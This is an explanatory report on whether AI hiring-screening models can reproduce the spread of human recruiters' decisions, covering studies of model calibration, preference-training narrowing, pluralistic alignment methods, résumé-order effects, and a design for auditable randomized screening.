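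A model that spreads its guesses across the options will do well wherever people are divided. Liu and colleagues noticed that one model's stated percentages fitted Mongolia better than almost any other country, even though the model had been trained on virtually no Mongolian text. The model's guesses were spread almost evenly over the options, and so was Mongolian opinion. Similarly, a coin toss scores well on a borderline application because people's decisions on it are split.

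A hiring model might state that 55% of recruiters would advance an application, yet reject that application every time it has to decide. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the stated percentages are accurate, but those percentages wouldn't describe how the software treats applicants.

Liu and colleagues propose blending the two distributions so that the result keeps most of the human spread but favours the answer the model would actually give. In tests with six models on three opinion surveys, the reported distribution and the model's behaviour had the same top answer on 95.6% of questions, up from 71.6%, while the distance from the human answers grew from 28.8% to 33.8%.

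An employer may not need the blend. If its software draws a decision at random from the model's stated percentages, the model's most probable answer plays no part, and shifting the percentages towards that answer only adds error. If the model makes the decision itself, the blend doesn't give the rate at which it picks each option. Suppose the model's option probabilities put 90% on "reject" and its stated percentages put 45% there. An equal-weight blend gives 67.5%, but the model still rejects the applicant in 90% of draws, so anyone auditing that system should count its decisions.

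### How alignment training changed the picture

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after alignment training and found that the training usually moved the models' answers further from human distributions. On questions from a global opinion survey, the Jensen-Shannon distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for LLaMA2 13B. The distance from Japanese and German answers also rose. The one exception was GPT-3 on a personality test, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44, but Sorensen and colleagues weren't sure that the two OpenAI models they compared were the same model before and after training.

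*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, by Lake, Choi and Durrett, offers another reading of the lost diversity on open-ended questions, where one longer answer can cover several views. They classified the stance of each response as "yes", "no" or "both". A model that used to split evenly between "yes" and "no" might now say "both" every time. Screening software that accepts only "advance" or "reject" has no equivalent of "both", so if a model stops giving one of those replies, the view behind it disappears from the model's decisions.

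### Forced choices outside hiring

Screening involves picking someone rather than giving an opinion. Two experiments come closer to this than opinion surveys do, because people and models chose between the same options.

In the word-and-object game that Franke and colleagues ran, 302 people each played four of 100 versions, which differed in details such as the colours and shapes of the objects. GPT-3.5's probabilities varied widely between versions, and on some they clearly favoured an option that didn't identify the right object. People's choices didn't follow that pattern. A standard theory of communication fitted the human data well while predicting the same shares for every version, so the model mostly erred by adding variation that people didn't show. Each version had only about six human answers in each half of the game, which was too few to measure the split precisely but enough to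 rule out the model's predictions.

Franke and colleagues then tried three ways of pooling GPT-3.5's predictions to reproduce the human totals. The only one that worked for both halves of the game took the model's top answer on each version, counted how often each kind of option came top, and rescaled the counts. So a model that always gave one answer to each question could be made to fit the totals for people who disagreed.

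A much newer model gave a similar result on weightier choices. For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues wrote short biographies that differed in income, lifespan, working conditions and much else. They asked about 3,000 Americans and GPT-5.4 which life in a pair they would prefer for themselves. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person more often, about 66% of the time when it answered directly and about 68% when it reasoned first.

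Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 picks the option most people prefer in 86% of pairs when it answers directly and 92% when it reasons, and they can't rule out that the true figures are 100%. They say they aren't asking whether the model mimics the distribution of human responses, but their results suggest that it doesn't. When they repeated a pair, the model made the same choice about 92% of the time without reasoning and 94% with it, while people who saw a pair again four weeks later made the same choice 74% of the time.

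On average, 71% of people's choices in a pair went to the more popular life and 29% to the other. A model that always chose the more popular life would agree with people as often as any method of guessing could, but its average total variation distance from the human distribution would be 0.29. GPT-5.4 is close to being such a model, so it predicts what most people want very well but poorly reflects how much they differ.

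The same study shows that "the human distribution" can mean either the answers people give on a given day or their more settled views. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that removing the noise within each person's answers widens the average split from 71:29 to 80:20. An employer would also have to decide which of the two to match for recruiters, and it couldn't calculate the settled split without asking some recruiters twice.

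Telling GPT-5.4 more about each respondent didn't meaningfully improve its predictions. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave it the respondent's age, sex and family situation, and in another test added the respondent's attitudes to matters such as work, money and risk. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to reproduce the decisions of a group of recruiters by describing each recruiter to a model.

### Repeating the same screening decision

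Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, give the most direct evidence on how much current models vary when they screen applications. For each of 200 real job postings, they had GPT-5.5 write a strong résumé, a weak one, and a borderline one that met only some of the requirements. In the simpler of their two procedures, a model reads a résumé and a posting in one call and scores the match from the employer's and the candidate's points of view. The application advances if the two scores average at least 0.75.

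They ran this three times on 191 of the borderline pairs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Few applications passed, so they also applied lower cut-offs to the scores they had already collected. A pair counts as mixed if it passed in one or two of the three runs. The last column of the table gives the calculated maximum number of mixed pairs expected from independent random draws with the same overall pass rate. This maximum occurs when every pair has the same chance of passing.

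| Model and cut-off | Passes in 573 decisions | Mixed pairs out of 191 | Most mixed pairs expected from random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 0.75 | 26 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5, 0.59 | 150 | 15 | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 0.75 | 37 | 5 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 0.575 | 102 | 14 | 84 |

Gao and Jiang's experiment shows that the models' decisions are stable, but not how far they are from human decisions, because no recruiters were asked to judge the applications. If recruiters had split 40:60 on every application, a matched model would have given mixed decisions on about 138 of the 191 pairs, far more than the models did. But "borderline" describes how Gao and Jiang built the résumés, not how much people disagreed about them. Perhaps nearly all recruiters would have rejected most of these candidates, in which case a matched model would also have varied very little.

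The lower cut-offs produced more mixed pairs because more scores lay close to them. A score that varies between 0.58 and 0.60 changes the decision at a cut-off of 0.59 but not at 0.75. An employer could therefore increase the variation just by moving the cut-off, but the extra variation would affect applicants with scores near the new cut-off, whether or not recruiters disagreed about them.

Three runs also miss some of the variation. At the lower cut-offs, 71 applications passed all three times under one model or the other. When Gao and Jiang ran those three more times, 11 failed at least once. An application with a 95% chance of passing will pass three runs in a row 86% of the time, so it will usually look certain to pass.

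In the more elaborate procedure, one model speaks for the candidate and another for the employer, and they exchange messages before a decision. This raised the number of mixed pairs to 28 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's pass rates were similar under both procedures, but it often advanced different applicants. It consistently advanced 43 applications in one call and 36 after a discussion, and only 24 were on both lists. Changing the procedure can evidently matter far more to an applicant than rerunning the same one. These results can't show which procedure was closer to recruiters' decisions, because there is no human distribution to compare them with.

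A model's decision can also be stable because it doesn't respond to relevant changes in the case. Roy and colleagues gave four open models a résumé for a backend software engineer, then removed three required qualifications. The average score MiniMax-M3 gave the résumé over 20 calls fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but when it had to answer "shortlist" or "reject", it shortlisted both versions every time. Presumably fewer recruiters would advance the weaker version. If so, a model that always advances both can't match the recruiters on both, and a test that only repeats one résumé wouldn't reveal this.

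### Variation that comes from the order of résumés

Some of the variation in models' choices comes from the order in which they see the candidates. Roy and colleagues also had the models choose between two résumés, one stronger than the other, and showed each pair in both orders. All four models chose the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. With four résumés, the models were most likely to choose the strongest if it came last, and less likely the closer it was to the top.

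Suppose a model always picks the second of two finalists. If an employer shuffles the résumés, each finalist wins half the time, and the employer could mistake this for the kind of disagreement that recruiters have. If 60 of 100 recruiters prefer Ana to Ben, the model's distance from them is only 0.10, which looks like a fairly good match. But if 90 prefer Ana, the model still picks her half the time, and the distance is 0.40. The model would split evenly between any two people, whereas how much recruiters disagree depends on who the finalists are.

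In the experiment with life stories, which story came first also had a significant effect on people's choices. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, the effect was about five times as strong as in people and went in the opposite direction. When it reasoned first, the effect was about 1.7 times as strong as in people and went in the same direction. So even if an employer wanted to reproduce recruiters' susceptibility to order, a model's would be a poor substitute.

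To detect the problem, the employer has to repeat the choice several times with the résumés in each order and compare the results for the two orders before averaging them. The average alone would hide the problem, because a model that always picks the second résumé would choose each finalist exactly 50% of the time, the same as a model that is evenly divided between them in either order.

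## How a model can be made to match a human distribution

Training on human preferences can turn a 60:40 split into 98:2, even if the training data record the split correctly. The objective that the training maximises causes this, and changing it is one of several ways to keep the split.

### Why preference training narrows answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually begins by training a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The model gives each answer a score, called its reward. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) state the standard assumption that the odds of people preferring one answer to another equal e raised to the difference between the two rewards. If 60 of 100 recruiters prefer "reject" for the borderline application, the odds are 1.5, so the reward for "reject" is higher by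 the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41.

The developer then trains the language model to get as much reward as possible, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y, π₀(y) is the starting model's, r(y) is the reward, and β sets the size of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best possible model is

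π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, rearrange the formula to give r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z and substitute it into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π*(y)). The first term is the same for every π. The second is β times the KL divergence between π and π*, so the objective is highest when the two are equal.

Dividing the formula for "reject" by the formula for "advance" cancels Z, so the trained model's odds of rejecting the application are the starting model's odds multiplied by 1.5^(1/β). The table shows how often the trained model rejects the application for several values of β and three starting models.

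| β | Start: rejects 50% | Start: rejects 80% | Start: rejects 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 83% | 23% |
| 1 | 60% | 86% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 90% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99.6% | 94% |

Only a model that starts evenly split and trains with β = 1 ends up matching the recruiters. With a small β, training exaggerates the majority's preference, and with a large β, the model mostly keeps its starting probabilities. Xiao and colleagues found that their starting models usually put nearly all the probability on one of two randomly generated answers. This may be because the answers differed in length, since longer answers are less probable. Length wouldn't affect a choice between two single words, but a starting model could still lean heavily towards "reject" for other reasons.

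A simple repair also follows from the formula. Sampling at a temperature of 1/β multiplies the logarithm of the odds by β, which would bring the first column back to 60% in every row and the other two columns close to it when β is small. In practice, the split may be lost before this stage. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that preference datasets typically replace several people's votes with the majority's choice. "Reject" wins every time in such data, so a reward model trained on it cannot learn that 40 recruiters disagreed.

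Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes the loss of diversity. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising expected reward, which the penalty only counteracts. The two-option case favours the second explanation, because without any penalty the model would reject every time. But Slocum and colleagues are right to criticise the penalty, because a single number, β, controls both how far the model may move from its starting point and how varied its answers are. They give the two effects separate weights.

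Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for variety, −ln π(y). The best model then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), which is 60:40 for the borderline application regardless of the starting model. The bonus encouraged gibberish in long answers, so they limited it to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model. Compared with ordinary training, this version reduced the divergence from the reward model's preferences by 29% for one model and 41% for another. Gibberish should be less of a problem in a forced choice, which has only two valid answers.

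A proof about the best possible model doesn't guarantee that training will find that model, though. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites earlier work in which a bonus for variety failed to prevent narrowing once a model had become confident in a poor answer, and calls practical solutions elusive. *Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) still treats the narrowing as an open problem.

### Training on the recruiters' shares

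A developer can also do without rewards and train the model directly on how often recruiters choose each option. If a share p of recruiters would advance an application and the model advances it with probability q, the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this function is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when it is above. The loss is therefore lowest when the model matches the recruiters, at q = p. The same result holds with more than two options, because the loss is then a constant plus the KL divergence between the human distribution and the model's. For the borderline application, the loss is 0.67 if the model advances it 40% of the time, 0.69 if it does so 50% of the time and 1.58 if it does so 2% of the time.

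In principle, a model could learn from many similar applications, each read by one recruiter, instead of needing 100 readings of every application, because single decisions give the same loss on average as the shares do. Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021), in *Distributed NLI*, accept this in theory but warn that the resulting probabilities may be unreliable.

In one study, the task was to predict how people would divide over whether one sentence follows from another. The data included many examples with one label and a few with 100 human judgements each. Running a model many times with random parts switched off, and averaging the results, improved its predictions without using the repeated judgements. Adjusting its outputs to fit the examples with 100 judgements improved the predictions further, but the best results were still far below estimated human performance.

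Zhou and colleagues mention company recruiting as a possible use. They want the system to pass on the distribution of opinions to the person making the decision or to another program, which is different from drawing a decision from it. They also checked the judgements for mistakes and found that in four of 100 examples, more than a tenth were plainly wrong. An employer should check its recruiters' decisions in the same way, because cross-entropy gives careless decisions as much weight as considered ones.

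Jo used this loss to train a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on survey shares from 70% of 1,506 Pew Research Center opinion questions. On questions it hadn't seen, the model's average earthmover distance from the human answers was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model. Using the best single temperature for all questions reduced the original model's distance to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires already knowing the human answers.

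Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, used cross-entropy on a much wider range of material. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including surveys, personal preferences and random number draws. Each training example described a task and listed many answers in random order, often from the same person. The model had to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it. It had only the description when predicting the first answer, so its best strategy was to match the distribution of real answers. It learned from later answers to adjust to the particular person or process. The model went through the data only once, which makes it harder to memorise individual answers.

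Spectrum Tuning starts from pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. In tests of three such models on seven new datasets, it brought the models closer to the target distributions in 10 of 21 comparisons, made no clear difference in another 10 and moved them further away in one. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the targets was 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning, 0.083 for the pretrained models and 0.228 for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions, which most people use.

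Most of the improvement over an ordinary chat model comes from starting with a pretrained one. But a pretrained model is awkward to use for screening, because in these tests it put only about half its probability on valid answers, while the tuned models put over 90% there. The tuned models did worse than instruction-tuned ones on general ability tests. Sorensen and colleagues think that chatting well and matching distributions may conflict so fundamentally that they will require separate models. An employer could use a separate model for screening, since screening software doesn't have to chat, but many commercial developers don't offer their pretrained models.

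### Combining simulated perspectives

An employer without data on how recruiters' decisions vary could have a model simulate different kinds of recruiter and combine their answers. Modular Pluralism, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2024, does something similar for public opinion. According to *Demographic Pluralism*, it fine-tunes a separate model on texts from each of several broad communities, gets an answer distribution from each model, and averages the distributions. It needs texts from every community but no survey answers. Jo objects that the method assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

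*Demographic Pluralism* introduces a method that needs no training. Given a survey question and a country, a model chooses relevant characteristics, such as age, sex and education, and lists the possible combinations. Public statistics provide each combination's share of the population, assuming that the characteristics are independent. The model removes implausible groups. For each remaining group, it writes a typical persona and several different viewpoints that such people might hold. It then predicts an answer distribution from each viewpoint and averages these predictions within each group and then across groups.

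This reduced the Jensen-Shannon distance from real answers by 8.4% to 26.4% compared with Modular Pluralism, depending on the model and on whether the test used all 28,763 combinations of country and question or only a subset about health and the environment. On the full set, the distances remained fairly large, at 0.27 to 0.29.

Training a model on real survey distributions gave the best result in this comparison, a distance of 0.217 with Mistral 7B, but it was less dependable than *Demographic Pluralism*. With three other models, the same training gave distances of 0.314 to 0.539, while *Demographic Pluralism* stayed below 0.3.

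Weighting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by their estimated shares of the population. If the simulated groups were accurate, weighting by population share should have worked better. *Demographic Pluralism* reports that errors were greater for larger groups, which helps explain the result. It also suggests that some of the benefit comes from averaging many varied guesses rather than from accurately predicting each group's views.

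Demographic groups may be the wrong units. In his doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) finds that grouping people by the values behind their judgements predicts their answers far better than sorting them into the same number of demographic groups. An employer might usefully divide recruiters into those who insist on experience and those who look for potential. No public statistics show how many recruiters are in each group, so the employer would have to ask them.

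### A set of reward models

Halpern and colleagues still use reward models, but they train several and give each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the models that score the first higher have a combined weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. For example, three reward models might have weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If only the first model scores "advance" higher for the borderline application, the set reproduces the recruiters' 40:60 split. If the first and third models score "advance" higher for another application, that application has a 65% chance of being advanced.

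Developers can use each reward model to train a separate version of the language model that applies one standard consistently. To match the human distribution, the software picks a version at random according to the reward models' weights in the mixture and returns its answer. The narrow range of answers from each reward-trained version is no longer a problem, because the variety comes from having several versions.

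Halpern and colleagues build the set one model at a time. They train the first reward model on the shares of people who prefer each answer and the next on whatever error remains, then recalculate all the weights. The method doesn't require knowing who made which judgement, but it does require several judgements of each pair. Their four datasets averaged between 3.5 and 10 per pair, although in one of them the judgements came from models. On all four, sets of two to four reward models matched the shares better than any single reward model that always picks a winner could. The gains tapered off after about six models.

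These simulated judges don't correspond to real people. Suppose 40% of recruiters would advance a specialist and 40% would advance a generalist. These could be the same lenient recruiters or two groups with opposite tastes, and the shares alone don't show which. Halpern and colleagues accept this and look for any set of judges that fits the shares. An employer that wants to reproduce its recruiters' actual standards would have to record who made each decision.

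Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward models that disagree with most people, though this makes calibration somewhat worse. But their guarantee is weak where opinion is divided. In one dataset, the average majority was 74%, so even the best reward model disagreed with a randomly chosen person at least 26% of the time. The proof then doesn't rule out giving up to half the weight to reward models that disagree with people more than 78% of the time. The method would also keep any prejudice that most recruiters share, as would requiring a minimum level of support for each option.

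With three options, such as "advance", "reject" and "hold", pairwise comparisons don't determine how many people would rank each one first, so the employer would have to ask for rankings or first choices. Halpern and colleagues recommend random selection among their models mainly for creative work and recommendation systems, and they warn that calibration may not suit highly contested or sensitive issues.

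### What carries over to new questions and topics

Employers always have to screen applications that recruiters haven't judged, so a matching method is useful only if it generalises. Jo tested this by training on one of eight survey topics at a time and measuring the change on the others. Almost every combination improved, and the largest gains were between related topics. Training on politics or COVID-19 helped with questions about trust in institutions, and training on attitudes to technology companies helped with questions about online life. By analogy, a model trained on decisions about hospital nurses might transfer well to care-home nurses and less well to software engineers, but Jo didn't test this.

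Open answers were much harder to match. Jo also trained the model on *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess the most common answers from 100 people. The average total variation distance fell by only 0.07 on new questions, to 0.67, compared with 0.14 on the training questions. Forced choices are easier in this respect because the model is given the options.

The training had side effects that would have been hard to predict. After training on opinion surveys, the model scored lower on a general-knowledge test that used the same multiple-choice format. After training on *Family Feud*, it scored higher on that test, but about one in three of its short stories stopped too early and its jokes lost their punchlines. If training for one task can unexpectedly damage performance on another, an employer should retest whether a screening model can still identify a missing licence or a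 relevant qualification.

Most of the evidence in these studies comes from opinion surveys, with some from personality questionnaires, film and book preferences, ratings of chatbot answers and judgements about pairs of sentences. None of the studies tested hiring decisions. Thousands of people may answer the same short survey question, whereas each CV is long and different and usually has one reader. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters where the papers give a size.

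### A design for screening

An employer that wanted to match its recruiters' decisions could use the model only to estimate how often they would advance an application, and have ordinary software decide at random with that probability. The model wouldn't have to produce randomness, so the employer could use one whose temperature it can't control.

First, several recruiters read a sample of applications, and the employer trains or adjusts a model to predict the share of recruiters who would advance each application. The employer holds back some of the sample to test the predictions.

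Next, the employer excludes unacceptable grounds for a decision. It removes names and photographs from the applications that the recruiters and the model see, and it corrects any remaining gap between groups that it can't justify. Fixed requirements stay outside the draw, so an applicant without a compulsory licence has no chance of an interview, and anyone the employer has promised to interview is certain to get one.

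The software then draws a number between 0 and 1 and advances the applicant if the number is below the estimated share. To let an auditor check the number, the software can calculate it from a secret key and the reference numbers of the applicant and the position, using a cryptographic hash function. The function always gives the same result for the same inputs, but nobody can predict that result without the key. The employer deposits the key with the auditor before applications open, so the employer can't try several keys and choose the outcome it likes. Each employer has its own key, which keeps draws at different employers independent.

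Suppose the estimated share for the borderline application is 40% and the applicant's number is 0.48. The software rejects her and records the share, the number and the version of the model. If she sends the same CV again, or moves a comma, her number is still 0.48, so resubmitting doesn't give her another draw. If she gains a qualification and the share rises to 55%, the software compares the same number with the new share and advances her. A real improvement can therefore help her, and it can't take away an interview she has already won.

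An applicant could still register twice under different email addresses, so the reference number has to belong to a verified person. She could also keep rewording her CV until the model's estimate happened to rise above 48%. The employer can prevent this by recalculating the share only when the facts in the application change.

Independent draws also make the number of interviews unpredictable. If 100 applicants each have a 40% chance, the employer will usually interview between 30 and 50. An employer with exactly 40 places can wait until everyone has applied, put the applicants in random order and give each a segment 0.4 units long on a line of 40 units. It then picks a random starting point in the first unit and interviews the applicants whose segments contain that point or any point a whole number of units after it. Each applicant still has a 40% chance, but the total is always 40. The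 auditor now has to check the order and the starting point, because applicants no longer have separate draws.

### One draw per application or one simulated recruiter per employer

With a set of reward models, the employer could instead draw one simulated recruiter at the start and use it for every application. The table compares this with a separate draw for each application, assuming that all the applications are borderline for the same reason. For example, the applicants may all be generalists, while 60% of recruiters want specialists.

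| | Separate draw for each application | One simulated recruiter per employer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of advancing at one employer | 40% | 40% |
| Two such applicants get the same decision | 52% of the time | Always |
| Number advanced out of 100 | Usually 30 to 50 | All or none |
| Reason for a rejection | The draw | A stable standard |

The fixed recruiter answers two of the main objections to matching, because the employer treats like cases alike and can explain its decisions. If employers choose their simulated recruiters independently, an applicant's chance of being rejected everywhere is the same as with separate draws. With five employers in a town, that chance is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

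With separate draws, about 8% of the town's generalists get five rejections, whereas with fixed recruiters there is an 8% chance that all of them do, and otherwise none does. Similarly, if one simulated recruiter penalised career breaks, every parent returning to work would face that penalty at the employers that drew that recruiter, but nowhere else. Fixing the recruiter for one position at a time, rather than for the whole employer, would limit how long any group was shut out.

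Simulating a particular person is also difficult. In one of Sorensen and colleagues' tests, models saw some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and predicted the next one. After Spectrum Tuning, the models were right 42% to 44% of the time, compared with 41% to 42% for the pretrained models. A simulated recruiter can apply a stable standard that doesn't closely match any real recruiter's.

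Choosing that standard at random also seems odd. If an employer can see that one simulated recruiter favors specialists and another favors generalists, it has good reason to pick the one that suits the job. The fixed recruiter is therefore most useful to an employer that has no view of its own, and that employer might do better to form one.

### How an auditor could check the draws

An auditor who sees only decisions has to estimate the frequency from repeated decisions. The software keeps each applicant's result, so the auditor needs many test applicants with the same CV, or a test mode that makes new draws. The table shows roughly how many draws the auditor needs when the employer claims a 40% chance. For the last three rows, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

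| True chance of advancing | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6 |
| 60% | 50 |
| 50% | 190 |
| 45% | 760 |

Six draws are enough in the first row because a model with a 40% chance of accepting would reject all six less than 5% of the time. Telling 40% from 50% takes about 190 draws, and halving the gap requires about four times as many. If each employer uses one simulated recruiter, it always makes the same decision on that CV, so the auditor would need about 190 employers.

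With access to the records, the auditor can check each draw exactly, without statistics, by recalculating the random number from the key and confirming that the decision follows from it. The auditor should also compare totals, in case some applications are missing from the records. If 1,000 applications have recorded chances that average 40%, about 370 to 430 of them should have advanced.

Neither check shows that the recorded chances match what recruiters would do. To test that, the auditor needs recruiters to do new readings. Suppose the auditor takes 200 applications with recorded chances of about 40% and sends each to one randomly chosen recruiter. If the recorded chances are right, the recruiters should advance about 40% of the applications, give or take 7 percentage points. But they would also advance about 40% if half the applications really had a 10% chance and the other half a 70%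 chance.

A second reading by a different recruiter exposes this error. If every application has a true share of 40%, two recruiters will agree on 52% of them. If half the applications have a true share of 10% and half have 70%, they will agree on 70%. About 60 applications with two readings each are enough to tell these cases apart.

To check that the draws are independent, the auditor has to link each applicant's records across employers, which a shared vendor can do. Among people with a 40% chance at each of two employers, 16% should advance at both if the draws are independent, but 40% would if the employers shared a draw. Comparing the recorded random numbers is a more sensitive test, because they should be uncorrelated between employers. With 400 people who applied to the same two employers, the correlation should be between about −0.1 and 0.1.

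Recorded chances also solve a problem with the pymetrics data, where lasting differences between applicants could look like the effect of a shared vendor. The auditor can multiply each applicant's chances of rejection across employers, then add up the results for all applicants. The total is the number of people expected to be rejected by every employer if the draws were independent. If the actual number is much higher, the draws were not independent.
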